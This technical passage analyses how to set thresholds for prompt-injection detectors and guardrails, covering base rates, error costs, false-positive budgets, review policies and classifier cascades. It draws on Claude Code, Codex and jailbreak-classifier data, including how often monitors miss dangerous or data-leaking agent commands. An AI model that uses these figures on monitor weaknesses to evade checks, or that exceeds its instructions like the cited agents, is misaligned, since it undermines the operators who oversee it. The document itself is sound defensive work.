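Most detectors return a score s between 0 and 1, rather than a likelihood ratio, and the score depends on the mix of inputs used in training. If s is calibrated on equal numbers of malicious and benign inputs, the likelihood ratio is s/(1 − s), so a likelihood ratio cutoff of L becomes a score threshold of L/(1 + L). At a cost ratio of 100, this threshold is 0.50 for chat, 0.91 for email and 0.9992 for web pages.

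For a score calibrated at some other base rate, π₀, the threshold t for a channel with base rate π satisfies:

t/(1 − t) = C_FP/C_FN × π₀/(1 − π₀) × (1 − π)/π

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* used a training set with 504 attacks among 694 prompts, which gives a realistic π₀ of 73%. That share is far higher than in any of the example channels. The next table converts the cutoffs for a score calibrated on that mix.

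| Channel | Threshold if calibrated at 50% attacks | If calibrated at 73% attacks | If calibrated for the channel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User chat | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.0099 |
| Email | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.0099 |
| Web pages | 0.9992 | 0.9997 | 0.0099 |

The last column shows the alternative, which is to correct the score and leave the threshold alone. The method in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) is to multiply the probability of each class by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For two classes, the corrected probability p is given by:

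p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × (1 − π₀)/π₀ × π/(1 − π)

An operator should either correct the score for the base rate or move the threshold, but not both. Suppose an email scores 0.95 on a detector calibrated on equal numbers of malicious and benign emails. If the operator moves the threshold to 0.91, the email is flagged. If the operator instead corrects the score, the probability that the email is malicious is 1.9%, which is above the cost cutoff of 0.99%, so the email is still flagged. An operator who does both counts the base rate twice, compares 1.9% with 91%, and lets the email through. An email would then need a likelihood ratio of nearly 10,000 to be flagged, instead of 10.

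Doing neither is also wrong, because comparing uncorrected scores like the 0.95 with a cutoff of 0.0099 would flag almost any email, even one that scored 0.02.

A simulation in *Posterior Adaptation With New Priors* (2020) shows that correcting a classifier's probabilities for a new class mix is equivalent to moving its decision boundary. A classifier built for two equally common classes received 8,000 items of one class and 2,000 of the other, and misclassified 15.9% of them. Either correction lowered the error rate to 11.2%. By calculation from the same distributions, applying both would have resulted in an error rate of about 13.7% and missed about 65% of the rarer class, compared with 38% with either correction alone.

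#### What the conversion assumes

Elkan proved the conversion assuming label shift, meaning that only the base rate changes. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) examined classifiers trained on equal numbers of each class and applied to mixes in which one class made up between 1% and 99% of the inputs. It adjusted the threshold using an estimate of that share. The adjusted threshold is optimal only if the estimate is correct and the change is pure label shift.

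The score must also be calibrated, but only at the cutoffs that might be used. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, a study of medical classifiers, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out that for a single decision, the score only has to put inputs on the correct side of the cutoff. If the base rate is uncertain, the score has to be calibrated over the whole range of possible cutoffs. In the running example, that range is 0.50 to 0.9992. Calibration at the upper end would be very hard to check, because only about one in 1,240 inputs that score 0.9992 on a balanced set should be benign, and estimating such a small share takes many thousands of such inputs.

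Precise thresholds are also pointless if scores bunch at the two extremes, as they did for hard-benign prompts in Shire and Kim's best detector.

#### Building the costs into training

A developer could instead build the cost ratio into training, for example by giving each attack 100 times the weight of a benign input. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on chest X-rays, weighting missed pneumonia 99 to 1, and compared it with ordinary training followed by an adjustment of the predictions. Adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted cost at every stage of training and in every run, and it also did better in a second test on a standard set of images.

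The proposed explanation is that heavy weights push all predictions towards the more heavily weighted class, which reduces the benefit of learning to tell the classes apart. The evidence comes from images, so it may not carry over to text. Keeping error costs out of training is also practical, because one detector usually serves several channels, and changing a threshold is much easier than retraining a model whenever a cost or base rate changes.

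### Does each channel need its own threshold?

The argument for separate thresholds depends on four claims: base rates differ between channels, differences in the costs of errors don't cancel out the differences in base rates, a given score means the same thing in every channel, and the application knows which channel a text came from.

Base rates almost certainly differ between channels, but nobody knows by how much. The web rate comes from measurement, though it is probably too low, and the chat and email rates in the running example are assumptions. The cutoff is roughly inversely proportional to the base rate, so a tenfold error in the base rate shifts the cutoff about tenfold. An operator can be fairly confident that flagging a random web page requires stronger evidence than flagging a message to a public chatbot, but has little basis for choosing 0.91 over 0.95 for email.

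The claim about costs can easily be false. Web pages would have the same cutoff as email if the cost of a missed attack, relative to the cost of a false alarm, were about 124 times as high for web pages. This could happen if a false alarm removes only one of ten search results, at a tenth of the cost of hiding a client's email, and the browsing agent can do about twelve times as much damage as the mail assistant. Both channels should then have a cutoff of 10, despite their very different base rates.

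If one assistant reads both channels with the same tools, however, an injection can do similar damage from either, so error costs are less likely to offset the difference in base rates. The loss depends on what the assistant can do next, so it may vary more between tasks than between channels. In Elkan's example of card payments, the cost of approving a fraudulent transaction is the transaction amount. A guardrail could similarly use a lower threshold for flagging when the assistant is about to send a file than when it is writing a summary.

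Scores are not comparable across channels, at least for some detectors. At the false-positive rates that Liu measured for ProtectAI v2, a flag has a likelihood ratio of at most 83 on business emails and at most 1.5 on τ-bench outputs. Separate thresholds are therefore more necessary, but an operator can't calculate them by correcting one threshold for the base rate.

The channel label is usually reliable when the application fetches the text itself, because the label can be set according to whether the application called a mail server or a web browser. It is a less reliable guide to who wrote the text, because people paste and quote text from other channels. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a study of injections in search results, assumed that the defender had no reliable information about who owned a page or where its text came from. Attackers may also move their text to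 the most lenient channel, which a later section discusses.

The argument therefore supports choosing a threshold for each channel, using measurements from that channel. A threshold calculated from rough base rates is only approximate.

The benefit of separate thresholds also depends on how much the assistant reads from each channel. At a cost ratio of 100, the example detector saves 80,010 per million emails and loses about 9,270 per million web pages. An assistant that read equal numbers of both would lose little by flagging in both channels. If it read more than about nine web pages for every email, the losses on web pages would exceed the savings on email.

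### A fixed false-positive budget

Many operators can't estimate the base rate or the cost ratio. They can instead set a maximum false-positive rate, α, and choose the threshold that catches the most attacks without exceeding it. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, named after two statisticians who used it for hypothesis tests.

Setting a threshold to limit the false positive rate (FPR) doesn't require a base rate, because the FPR depends only on benign inputs. In an example from *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a threshold of 1.65 keeps the FPR at 5% whatever the mix of classes. The threshold that minimises the total number of errors, however, falls to 0.65 when the other class becomes twice as common as the benign one, giving an FPR of 25.7%.

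A budget can also be based on how many false alarms staff can handle. If reviewers can handle 20 a day, the budget is 1% for a channel with 2,000 benign emails a day and 0.01% for one with 200,000 benign web pages a day. The same workload therefore leads to different thresholds, even without knowing how common attacks are in either channel.

#### Reading the threshold off benign scores

If the threshold is set so that a share α of a sample of benign inputs scores above it, the true FPR often exceeds the budget of α. With 1,000 inputs and a budget of 1%, this method puts ten inputs above the threshold. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated it on 1,000 data sets with a budget of 5%, and only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR within the budget. Cross-validation, which averages the FPR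 over several parts of the sample, did no better.

A threshold that exactly matches the budget on the sample will exceed it on new inputs about half the time, because the sample's highest scores vary by chance. When they are a little lower than is typical, the threshold ends up too low.

Tong and colleagues add a safety margin. Their method sorts n benign scores from lowest to highest and considers the k-th score as a threshold. The probability that its true FPR exceeds α is at most:

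Σ C(n, j) · (1 − α)^j · α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The operator picks the smallest k for which this sum is at most an accepted risk δ, such as 5%. With 1,000 benign inputs, a budget of 1% and a risk of 5%, k is 996, so only four inputs lie above the threshold instead of ten. With 10,000 inputs, about 83 may lie above it instead of 100. A larger sample therefore needs a smaller margin, which usually lets the detector catch more attacks.

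If the sample is too small, even its highest score gives too little assurance. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) states the minimum size, n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α). At a risk of 5%, this gives:

| False-positive budget | Minimum number of benign inputs |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

To limit false positives to 7 per million, the rate at which half its alarms would be correct, the web channel would need a sample of about 428,000 benign pages. With the minimum sample size, the threshold is the highest benign score, so a single odd document can set it so high that most attacks pass.

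The benign inputs must be independent of each other and must not come from the detector's training data. Ten replies that quote the same message, for example, aren't independent. If the inputs come from real traffic, they may include a few attacks. If these score highly, they raise the threshold, which keeps the false positive rate within its limit but lets more attacks through.

#### Why the budget may fail on new traffic

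Even with the safety margin, the guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution as the sample. Zhou and colleagues measured how well a limit on false positives held on new queries. Their detector scores the pages a search engine returns, withholds those above a threshold, and replaces them with pages from further down the ranking. Using a calibration set, they chose the threshold that caught the most malicious pages while withholding at most 0.5% of clean ones. At that threshold, 0.973853, the detector caught 80.4% of malicious pages and withheld 0.498% of clean ones.

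They then fixed the threshold and applied it to 300 new queries with three search methods. It withheld 0.59%, 0.62% and 0.65% of clean pages, which is 18% to 30% over budget. They had used the simple method without a safety margin, which they say guarantees nothing about new samples. Without the number of clean results in the calibration set, we can't tell how much of the excess was due to chance and how much to differences between the queries. Both sets came from one collection of scientific abstracts, so a change of channel could cause much larger errors, like those Tehabsim and colleagues found between curated prompts and real chat.

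Going over budget did little damage here, because the system replaced every page it withheld and the quality of the rankings barely changed. The benefit is harder to judge. With the search method BM25, the guardrail cut the share of cases in which a malicious page reached the top ten results from 94% to 16%. But when Zhou and colleagues gave 104 of the malicious pages to two small language models, they confirmed no case in which either model carried out the injected task, even without the guardrail, so the drop in exposure can't be used to estimate the losses avoided. The attacks were also fixed in advance and were of types the detector had seen in development.

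#### What a budget leaves open

A budget limits false alarms, but operators still need the base rate and the cost ratio to judge whether those alarms are worthwhile. For the web pages in the example, a 1% budget makes sense only if a missed attack is more than 1,380 times as harmful as a false alarm. Operators can first set a threshold from benign scores, then use the expected-cost rule to check whether any plausible base rate would justify it.

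### Detectors that rank well but fail at a low false-positive rate

A detector limited to a 1% false positive rate (FPR) can also miss almost every attack. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, which tests ranking and blocking separately, measured how many attacks detectors catch at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%. The study trained several models on three public data sets and tested them on others, including 339 injections mixed with 339 hard-benign prompts. It also tested LLM Guard, a security toolkit that uses ProtectAI v2.

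On this difficult mix, LLM Guard caught no attacks at an FPR of 1% and only one of the 339 at 5%. About 17 harmless prompts must have scored at least as high as nearly every attack. On a larger set with more ordinary benign prompts, it caught 33.3% of injections at an FPR of 5%, more than the other detectors in that comparison. A buyer who saw only one of these tests would badly misjudge LLM Guard.

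The model with the highest AUROC didn't always catch the most attacks at a low false positive rate (FPR). On the difficult mix, a simple model based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught 23.2% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. A DeBERTa model had a lower AUROC of 0.88 but caught 35.2% at the same FPR. These are averages over three training runs, and DeBERTa's result varied so much between runs that its lead is uncertain.

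Some of the failures may be artefacts of small test sets. One combined detector had an AUROC of 0.91 on prompts like those in its training data but caught nothing at an FPR of 1%. That test set had only 40 benign prompts, so an FPR of 1% allowed no false alarms. A single harmless prompt with a top score was therefore enough to bring the TPR to zero.

The more likely cause is that a few harmless prompts score higher than most attacks, which hardly affects an average over all pairs. The study suggests poor calibration instead, but did not measure it. Poor calibration doesn't fit the figures for a fixed FPR, because they depend only on the order of the scores, which standard calibration methods leave unchanged.

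Coarse scores can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a guardrail that checks an agent's tool calls and their outputs, reports tests of several language models as detectors. The smallest GPT-4.1 model, gpt-4.1-nano, had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught no attacks at an FPR of 1%. When it caught 80% of attacks, its precision was 98.2%, which implies about seven false alarms among 500 benign samples, or an FPR of about 1.5%. Its detection rate therefore rose from zero to 80% when the FPR rose by about half a percentage point. The model probably gave the same high confidence to hundreds of inputs, so no threshold could separate them. The default model, gpt-4.1-mini, caught 98.6% of attacks at an FPR of 1%.

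#### Using measured points to choose a threshold

The expected-cost rule applies to the likelihood ratio of a score at the threshold, while the likelihood ratio of a flag is an average over all scores above it. Operators can approximate the ratio at the threshold by taking two published operating points and dividing the increase in TPR by the increase in FPR.

On the larger injection set in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, a RoBERTa model caught 10.0% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, 30.8% at 5% and 47.3% at 10%. The likelihood ratio is about 10 for the inputs flagged at the 1% threshold, 5.2 for those added by moving to 5%, and 3.3 for those added by moving to 10%. If the same rates held in the example channels and the cost ratio were 100, the results would be as follows:

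- In chat, the cutoff is 1, so even the step to an FPR of 10% pays.
- In email, the cutoff is 10, so an FPR of 1% roughly breaks even and anything looser loses money.
- On web pages, the cutoff is 1,240, so none of these thresholds is worth using.

An operator who is unwilling to block one harmless chat message in ten has probably set the cost ratio too high. The calculation is still useful because it shows what that ratio implied.

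### How products expose the threshold

Commercial guardrails usually let customers choose a threshold but leave them to estimate the base rate and the cost of each error. In OpenAI's guardrail, developers set a minimum confidence between 0 and 1, and the example configuration uses 0.7. If the confidence were calibrated for the channel, the expected-cost rule would justify 0.7 only if a false alarm cost 2.3 times as much as a missed attack, which few operators would accept.

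The published test used 500 malicious and 500 benign synthetic samples. If the confidence were calibrated on that mix, 0.7 would correspond to a likelihood ratio of 2.3, and the implied cost ratio would be about 42 in the example's chat channel, 430 in email and 53,000 on web pages. OpenAI doesn't claim the confidence is calibrated on either mix, so 0.7 is best treated as a starting point for tests on the developer's own traffic.

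Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a filter that scores each prompt from 1 to 99, where a low score means the prompt is likely an injection. It suggests blocking scores below 50 for strict protection, below 30 for most applications, and below 20 to stop only the clearest attacks. The guide gives no TPR or FPR for these cutoffs, so customers have to measure both themselves.

Customers can set separate thresholds for different parts of an application by limiting each rule to one web address, such as the one that receives chat messages. The address shows where a request arrived but not who wrote its text. A rule can also combine the score with other signals, such as a sign that the sender is a bot. If messages from bots have a higher base rate of attacks, the expected-cost rule supports flagging them on weaker evidence.

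Cloudflare recommends first logging, but not blocking, prompts that score below a cutoff such as 40. Customers then review the log, lower the cutoff if too many of the prompts are harmless, raise it if attacks are getting through, and switch to blocking once they are satisfied. The log is good for finding false alarms, but an attack that scores 60 never appears in it, so a customer who relies on the log alone could keep lowering the cutoff to avoid false alarms without seeing the attacks that the rule misses.

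## Choosing between blocking, review and a second check

In the running example's email channel, an application that blocked every flagged message would hide about eleven harmless emails for each malicious one. Blocking isn't the only possible response to a flag, however. The application can also:

- allow the text, perhaps with a warning to the assistant;
- remove the suspect passage and pass on the rest;
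- withhold tools for the rest of the task, so that the assistant can read and summarise but can't send mail or make payments;
- ask the user before the assistant acts;
- send the text to a reviewer, who may be a person or a slower, more accurate model.

The coding agent Claude Code combines several of these measures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector that scans tool outputs and adds a warning to suspicious text, which the agent still reads. A separate classifier checks the agent's commands before they run. If the classifier denies a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user.

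### Two cutoffs from three costs

The simplest policy of this kind has three actions: allow, review and block. It adds the cost of one review, C_R, to the expected costs of allowing an input (p·C_FN) and blocking it ((1 − p)·C_FP). If the reviewer is always right, review is the cheapest action when:

C_R/C_FN < p < 1 − C_R/C_FP

*From Detection to Decision* uses illustrative costs of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a missed attack and 0.5 for a review. At those costs, the application should allow inputs with less than a 0.5% chance of being malicious, block those above 50%, and review the rest. The next table applies these costs to inputs that the example detector has flagged.

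| Channel | Chance that a flagged input is malicious | Cost of allowing | Cost of reviewing | Cost of blocking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| User chat | 48% | 48 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Email | 8.3% | 8.3 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Web pages | 0.07% | 0.07 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

Review is clearly better than blocking for email and almost equal to it for chat, but a flagged web page isn't worth a reviewer's time. If the loss assigned to a review were above 0.99, almost as much as for a false alarm, review would never have the lowest expected loss.

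When both kinds of error cost 1 and a review costs c, the cutoffs are c and 1 − c. This is Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates it with c = 0.2, where only inputs with a probability of being malicious below 20% or above 80% would get an automatic decision. The rule needs accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an alternative for operators without them, which uses labelled data to find the two points on the ROC curve that minimise the total cost.

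### Reviewers who miss attacks

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, run an imperfect test first, or do nothing. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for the two cutoffs around such a test, leaving out the cost of the test itself. With that cost added, and with t for the reviewer's TPR and f for the reviewer's FPR, the cutoffs are:

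allow below (C_R + f·C_FP) / (t·C_FN + f·C_FP)

block above ((1 − f)·C_FP − C_R) / ((1 − f)·C_FP + (1 − t)·C_FN)

Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of attacks and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless inputs. With the same costs as before, the lower cutoff rises only from 0.5% to 0.6%, but the upper cutoff falls from 50% to 4.1%. The application should now block a flagged email without review, because blocking has an expected cost of 0.92, while review has an expected cost of about 1.37 (0.5 for the review, 0.83 for missed attacks and 0.05 for wrongly rejected emails). Review is better than blocking in this channel only if the reviewer catches at least 95.5% of attacks.

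Human reviewers may miss most of the dangerous requests they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when Claude Code asked users to approve commands, as it normally did, they approved 97% of the requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

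With a TPR of 13.6% and the same FPR of 5%, the lower cutoff (4.0%) is higher than the upper one (0.5%), so review is never the best of the three actions. The drop in refusals resembles the fatigue that Axelsson expected among security officers. The testers weren't security officers, though, and they may have been less careful because their own files weren't at risk. The company also published the study to support a change to its product. A reviewer who sees only suspicious inputs would probably do better than users who mostly see routine requests.

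Guessing the cutoffs is risky. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, most doctors said they wouldn't treat suspected tuberculosis unless its probability was at least 20% to 50%, whereas calculations from the harms involved put the threshold at 2% to 3%. This may be because doctors give more weight to harm from a treatment they chose than to harm from a disease they left untreated. An operator might similarly give too much weight to false alarms, which users complain about.

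### Milder actions have lower thresholds

Suppose an action costs h when the input is harmless and prevents a share s of the expected loss when it is an attack. It is better than allowing the input when:

p > h / (h + s·C_FN)

The next table applies this to a flagged email, again assigning a loss of 1 to blocking a harmless email and 100 to missing an attack. The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's testers, and the other values of h and s are assumptions.

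| Action | h | s | Better than allowing above | Cheapest of all actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Add a warning | 0.01 | 50% | 0.02% | 0.02% to 0.3% |
| Remove the passage | 0.1 | 80% | 0.12% | 0.3% to 1.3% |
| Withhold tools | 0.3 | 95% | 0.31% | 1.3% to 12% |
| Send to a reviewer | 0.55 | 90% | 0.61% | Never |
| Ask the user | 0.1 | 13.6% | 0.73% | Never |
| Block | 1 | 100% | 0.99% | Above 12% |

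If these costs held in every channel, a flag from the same detector would lead the system to attach a warning to a web page, withhold tools for an email and block a chat message. Warnings make the detector useful on web pages, even though blocking flagged pages would do more harm than good.

Review is never the best choice here because withholding tools is more effective and takes fewer resources. However, the application can't withhold the sending tool if the user has asked the assistant to send a reply. Removing only the injected passage requires a detector that can locate it. Otherwise, the application has to replace the whole text, as *RAISED* did with tool responses.

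### What a false alarm costs in each channel

| Channel | Effect of a false alarm | Who notices | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chat | Refuses a legitimate request | The user, immediately | Yes, if the user rephrases instead of leaving |
| Email | Hides a message | Perhaps nobody until a deadline has passed | Yes, if the system keeps a copy, but lost time is gone |
| Web pages | Skips one of several sources | Hardly anyone | Yes, the assistant can fetch the page again |
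| Tool outputs | Stops a task or denies one step | The user or the agent, immediately | Usually, though half-finished changes may need repair |

When a guardrail wrongly refuses a user, the operator loses some goodwill but learns of the mistake from the complaint. A wrongly blocked email can do more harm and produce no complaint, so an operator who judges the threshold by complaints will underestimate the damage. Skipping a web page usually does little harm if another page can replace it, as in Zhou and colleagues' search experiment.

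How much a blocked action disrupts a task depends on whether the agent can recover. Anthropic reports a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 commands from its employees' sessions. If errors are independent, about a third of sessions with 100 commands would have at least one false alarm. Ending all those sessions would make the agent hard to use, but after a denial the agent usually needs only one retry. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behaviour in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In its illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, a reviewing model denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

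Allowing an input can be the hardest action to reverse. Once the assistant has sent a contract to an attacker, nobody can recall it, but an application can restore a quarantined email or access to a withheld tool in seconds. When p is uncertain, this favours delaying the risky step while the rest of the task continues.

### Cascades

In a cascade, the second check examines only the inputs that the first one flags, so the first check's precision is the second check's base rate. If the second check also has a likelihood ratio of 90 and its errors are independent of the first check's, precision in the email channel rises from 8% to 89%.

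On web pages, a second check raises the share of flagged pages that contain an injection from about 0.07% to about 6%. Out of a million pages, the first check flags about seven injections and 10,000 harmless pages. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the second check also flags about 6.5 of those injections and 100 of the harmless pages. Together the two checks catch 81% of injections, compared with 90% for the first alone.

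At a cost ratio of 100, the cascade prevents losses of about 650 and causes false alarms that cost 100. Blocking web pages then becomes worthwhile if each of the 10,000 second checks costs less than about a twentieth of a false alarm.

#### Shared errors

This gain depends heavily on the two checks making independent errors. If the second check repeats a tenth of the first check's false alarms and flags its usual 1% of the rest, about 1,090 harmless pages per million remain flagged, precision is only 0.6%, and blocking is no longer worthwhile.

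Two detectors often make the same errors because they respond to the same features. A tutorial that quotes an injection contains the wording of a real one, so it may trigger any detector that learned from similar attacks. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, calculate that at a base rate of 5%, adding an independent second scorer to a weak first one would raise precision from 14% to 57%. They warn that the gain shrinks as errors become correlated, and recommend a second check that comes from a different provider, uses a different kind of evidence, or is a fixed rule.

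Two checks can also miss the same inputs. In Anthropic's study, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those (5%), compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands overall. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that a second check helps more when it reads a different kind of input from the first. The paper compared two kinds of classifier: ones that read the text of a conversation, and a probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal signals. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text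 classifiers.

Noumi and colleagues go further and regard two prompts to the same model as a single detector with extra delay. Measurements from Claude Code suggest this claim is too strong. Claude Code's two checks use the same model and the same prompt except for the final instruction. The first gives a one-word answer and is told to err towards blocking, while the second reasons before it answers. The second check removed about 95% of the first one's false alarms, reducing the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%.

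It also let through a larger share of dangerous commands. The miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for that group could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

#### Cascades in production

Two companies have published flag rates for cascades on real traffic. None of the systems in the table is a pure prompt injection detector.

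| System | First check | Sent to second check | Flagged at the end |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Jailbreak detector, Cunningham and colleagues | Probe | 5.5% of traffic | 0.05% of traffic |
| Claude Code, Anthropic | One-word answer | 8.5% of benign commands | 0.4% of benign commands |
| Codex, Trębacz and colleagues | Limits on what the agent may do unreviewed | 7.2% of actions | 0.07% of actions |

Cunningham and colleagues ran their system in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its false positive rate can't have been much above 0.05%, because nearly all the traffic was presumably harmless, but the flag rate doesn't show how many flags were correct. The system's main benefit was that it needed less computation. A single large classifier flagged slightly less traffic, 0.038%, but needed about 40 times as much computation. An earlier cascade used a small language model as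 its first check, and that model accounted for 77% of the total computation because it had to process all the traffic.

A cascade can also send only uncertain inputs to the second check and decide the rest immediately. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does this with two thresholds, and the amount of extra computation depends on the share of inputs that score between them. In a benchmark test of this approach, *CT0* (2026) escalated inputs that scored between 0.3 and 0.7, about 34% of the total. It caught 94.4% of harmful requests at an FPR of 14.8%. The reported precision was 98.4% because about nine in ten requests in the test set were harmful. At the same error rates, precision in the example's email channel would be about 0.6%.

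### The eBay study of deferral

The most direct test of an allow–review–block policy for prompt injection is in *From Detection to Decision*, an October 2026 paper by Lan and colleagues at eBay. They tested three detectors as the first check, or gate, on 47,611 inputs from four benchmarks. The detectors were two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 and Jev, a commercial model that its developer trained to return calibrated probabilities. Each gate sent inputs to GPT-5.5 for review, starting with those it was most uncertain about. They measured how many inputs each gate had to send before the whole system missed at most 1% of attacks.

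| Gate | Inputs sent to the reviewer | FPR of the whole system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 91.9% | 40.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 92.5% | 43.7% |
| Jev | 92.6% | 45.8% |

The gate therefore saved little time. A review took 3.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.04 seconds for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, and the combined system still averaged 3.7 seconds per input.

Much of this result is due to the test set being 88% attacks. At its default threshold, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 93.2% of them, so missed attacks made up 82% of all inputs. Even a system that sent the reviewer only missed attacks would have had to send about 81% of inputs. In a channel where one email in 1,000 is malicious, such a system would have to send fewer than one in 1,000.

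In practice, selection was far from perfect because the gate made its mistakes with high confidence. The attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed had an average score of 0.011, so most of them were near the back of a queue ordered by uncertainty. This problem could also occur in channels with few attacks.

The high system FPR came largely from the reviewer. Lan and colleagues had set its threshold to miss almost no attacks. On the data they used to set it, the reviewer caught every attack but rejected 98.6% of harmless inputs. A less strict threshold would have blocked fewer harmless inputs but missed more attacks.

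The results are a poor guide to a real deployment, as the cost figures show. At the illustrative costs, the three systems cost between 1.35 and 1.39 per input, while blocking everything would have cost only 0.12 because so few inputs were harmless. In the example's email channel, allowing everything would cost 0.10 per input, while an FPR of 41% would cost 0.41 in false alarms alone.

### Sharing a limited number of reviews

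Many operators can't review every input between the two cutoffs. A common solution is an alert budget, in which staff rank the flagged inputs and review only the top k each day. If all reviews take the same time, the best ranking is by the expected loss each review prevents, roughly p × C_FN for a reliable reviewer. Inputs from all channels can go into one list, so the operator doesn't have to set a fixed share of reviews for each channel.

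Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 chat messages, 10,000 emails and 100,000 web pages a day. The example detector flags 189 messages, 109 emails and about 1,000 pages, and staff can review 150 of these in total. A missed attack does 10 units of harm in chat and 100 in email or on a web page.

| How staff share the 150 reviews | Chat | Email | Web | Attacks found | Loss prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
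| In proportion to flags | 22 | 12 | 116 | 12 | 212 |
| By probability of attack | 150 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 714 |
| By expected loss | 41 | 109 | 0 | 29 | 1,095 |

If reviews are divided among channels in proportion to flags, most go to the channel where they are least useful. Reviewers who rank flags by expected loss find fewer attacks than those who rank by probability, but they prevent more harm. An attack in a web page would have to do about 114 times as much damage as one in an email before a flagged page should be reviewed ahead of a flagged email. These figures assume that the operator knows each channel's base rate. Ranking by raw detector scores would ignore both the base rates and the losses.

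A review is also worth more if the reviewer is likely to correct the detector. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, tested this with a probe and a larger model that both separated high-stakes conversations from ordinary ones. When inputs were ranked for review by the probe's uncertainty, a question about damaging someone's car came 100th out of 128, because the probe was confident that it was harmless. The question was therefore not sent to the larger model, which would have corrected the mistake. Pona and colleagues trained another probe to predict how much the larger model would improve each score. When 35% of inputs could be sent to the larger model, ranking by this prediction gave accuracy 2.8 percentage points higher than ranking by uncertainty.

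A fixed k also wastes reviews on quiet days and leaves attacks unreviewed during a large campaign. Ranking a day's inputs means waiting until the day ends, which is too late for an urgent email. Pona and colleagues instead use earlier data to set a threshold that keeps the share of inputs sent for review within the budget with 90% confidence. Their method can decide on each input as it arrives and can leave part of the budget unused, but the guarantee holds only while new inputs resemble the earlier data. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies queues for human reviewers and accounts for delay as well as the cost of review.

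Operators can often reduce the number of alarms before they add reviewers. For Codex, OpenAI recommends changing the agent's permissions when too many routine actions need review, so that common safe actions no longer trigger a review. OpenAI also let its automatic code reviewer miss slightly more bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because people bypass tools that are slow or noisy.

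The operator also needs a rule for inputs that nobody has time to review. Withholding tools until someone checks these inputs is safer than allowing them through, and the operator should log them as unchecked. Logging them as harmless would make the channel look safer on days when staff were overwhelmed. In the example, ranking by expected loss gives web pages no reviews, so staff wouldn't notice if attacks there became more common. Reserving a few reviews a day for randomly chosen inputs from each channel reduces that risk.

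## Estimating a channel's base rate from unlabelled traffic

Ranking reviews by expected loss requires knowing each channel's base rate, but the operator usually has only the detector's scores and no record of which messages were attacks. The share of messages it flags includes false alarms and leaves out missed attacks, but an operator who knows the detector's error rates on that channel can correct for both.

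### The corrected count

Let q be the share of inputs that the detector flags. Some flags come from attacks and the rest from benign inputs:

q = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

Solving for π gives the corrected count:

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In machine learning, the same formula is called the adjusted count. *Adjust Counting*, the documentation of a software library, gives it in terms of TPR and FPR.

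Suppose a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% flags 1.2% of a company's emails. The estimated base rate is the flag rate minus the FPR, divided by the TPR minus the FPR, which gives 0.2/89, or about 0.22%. A small error in the FPR can change this estimate a lot. If the detector's FPR on this company's emails is actually 1.2%, the estimate is zero, and every flag could be a false alarm.

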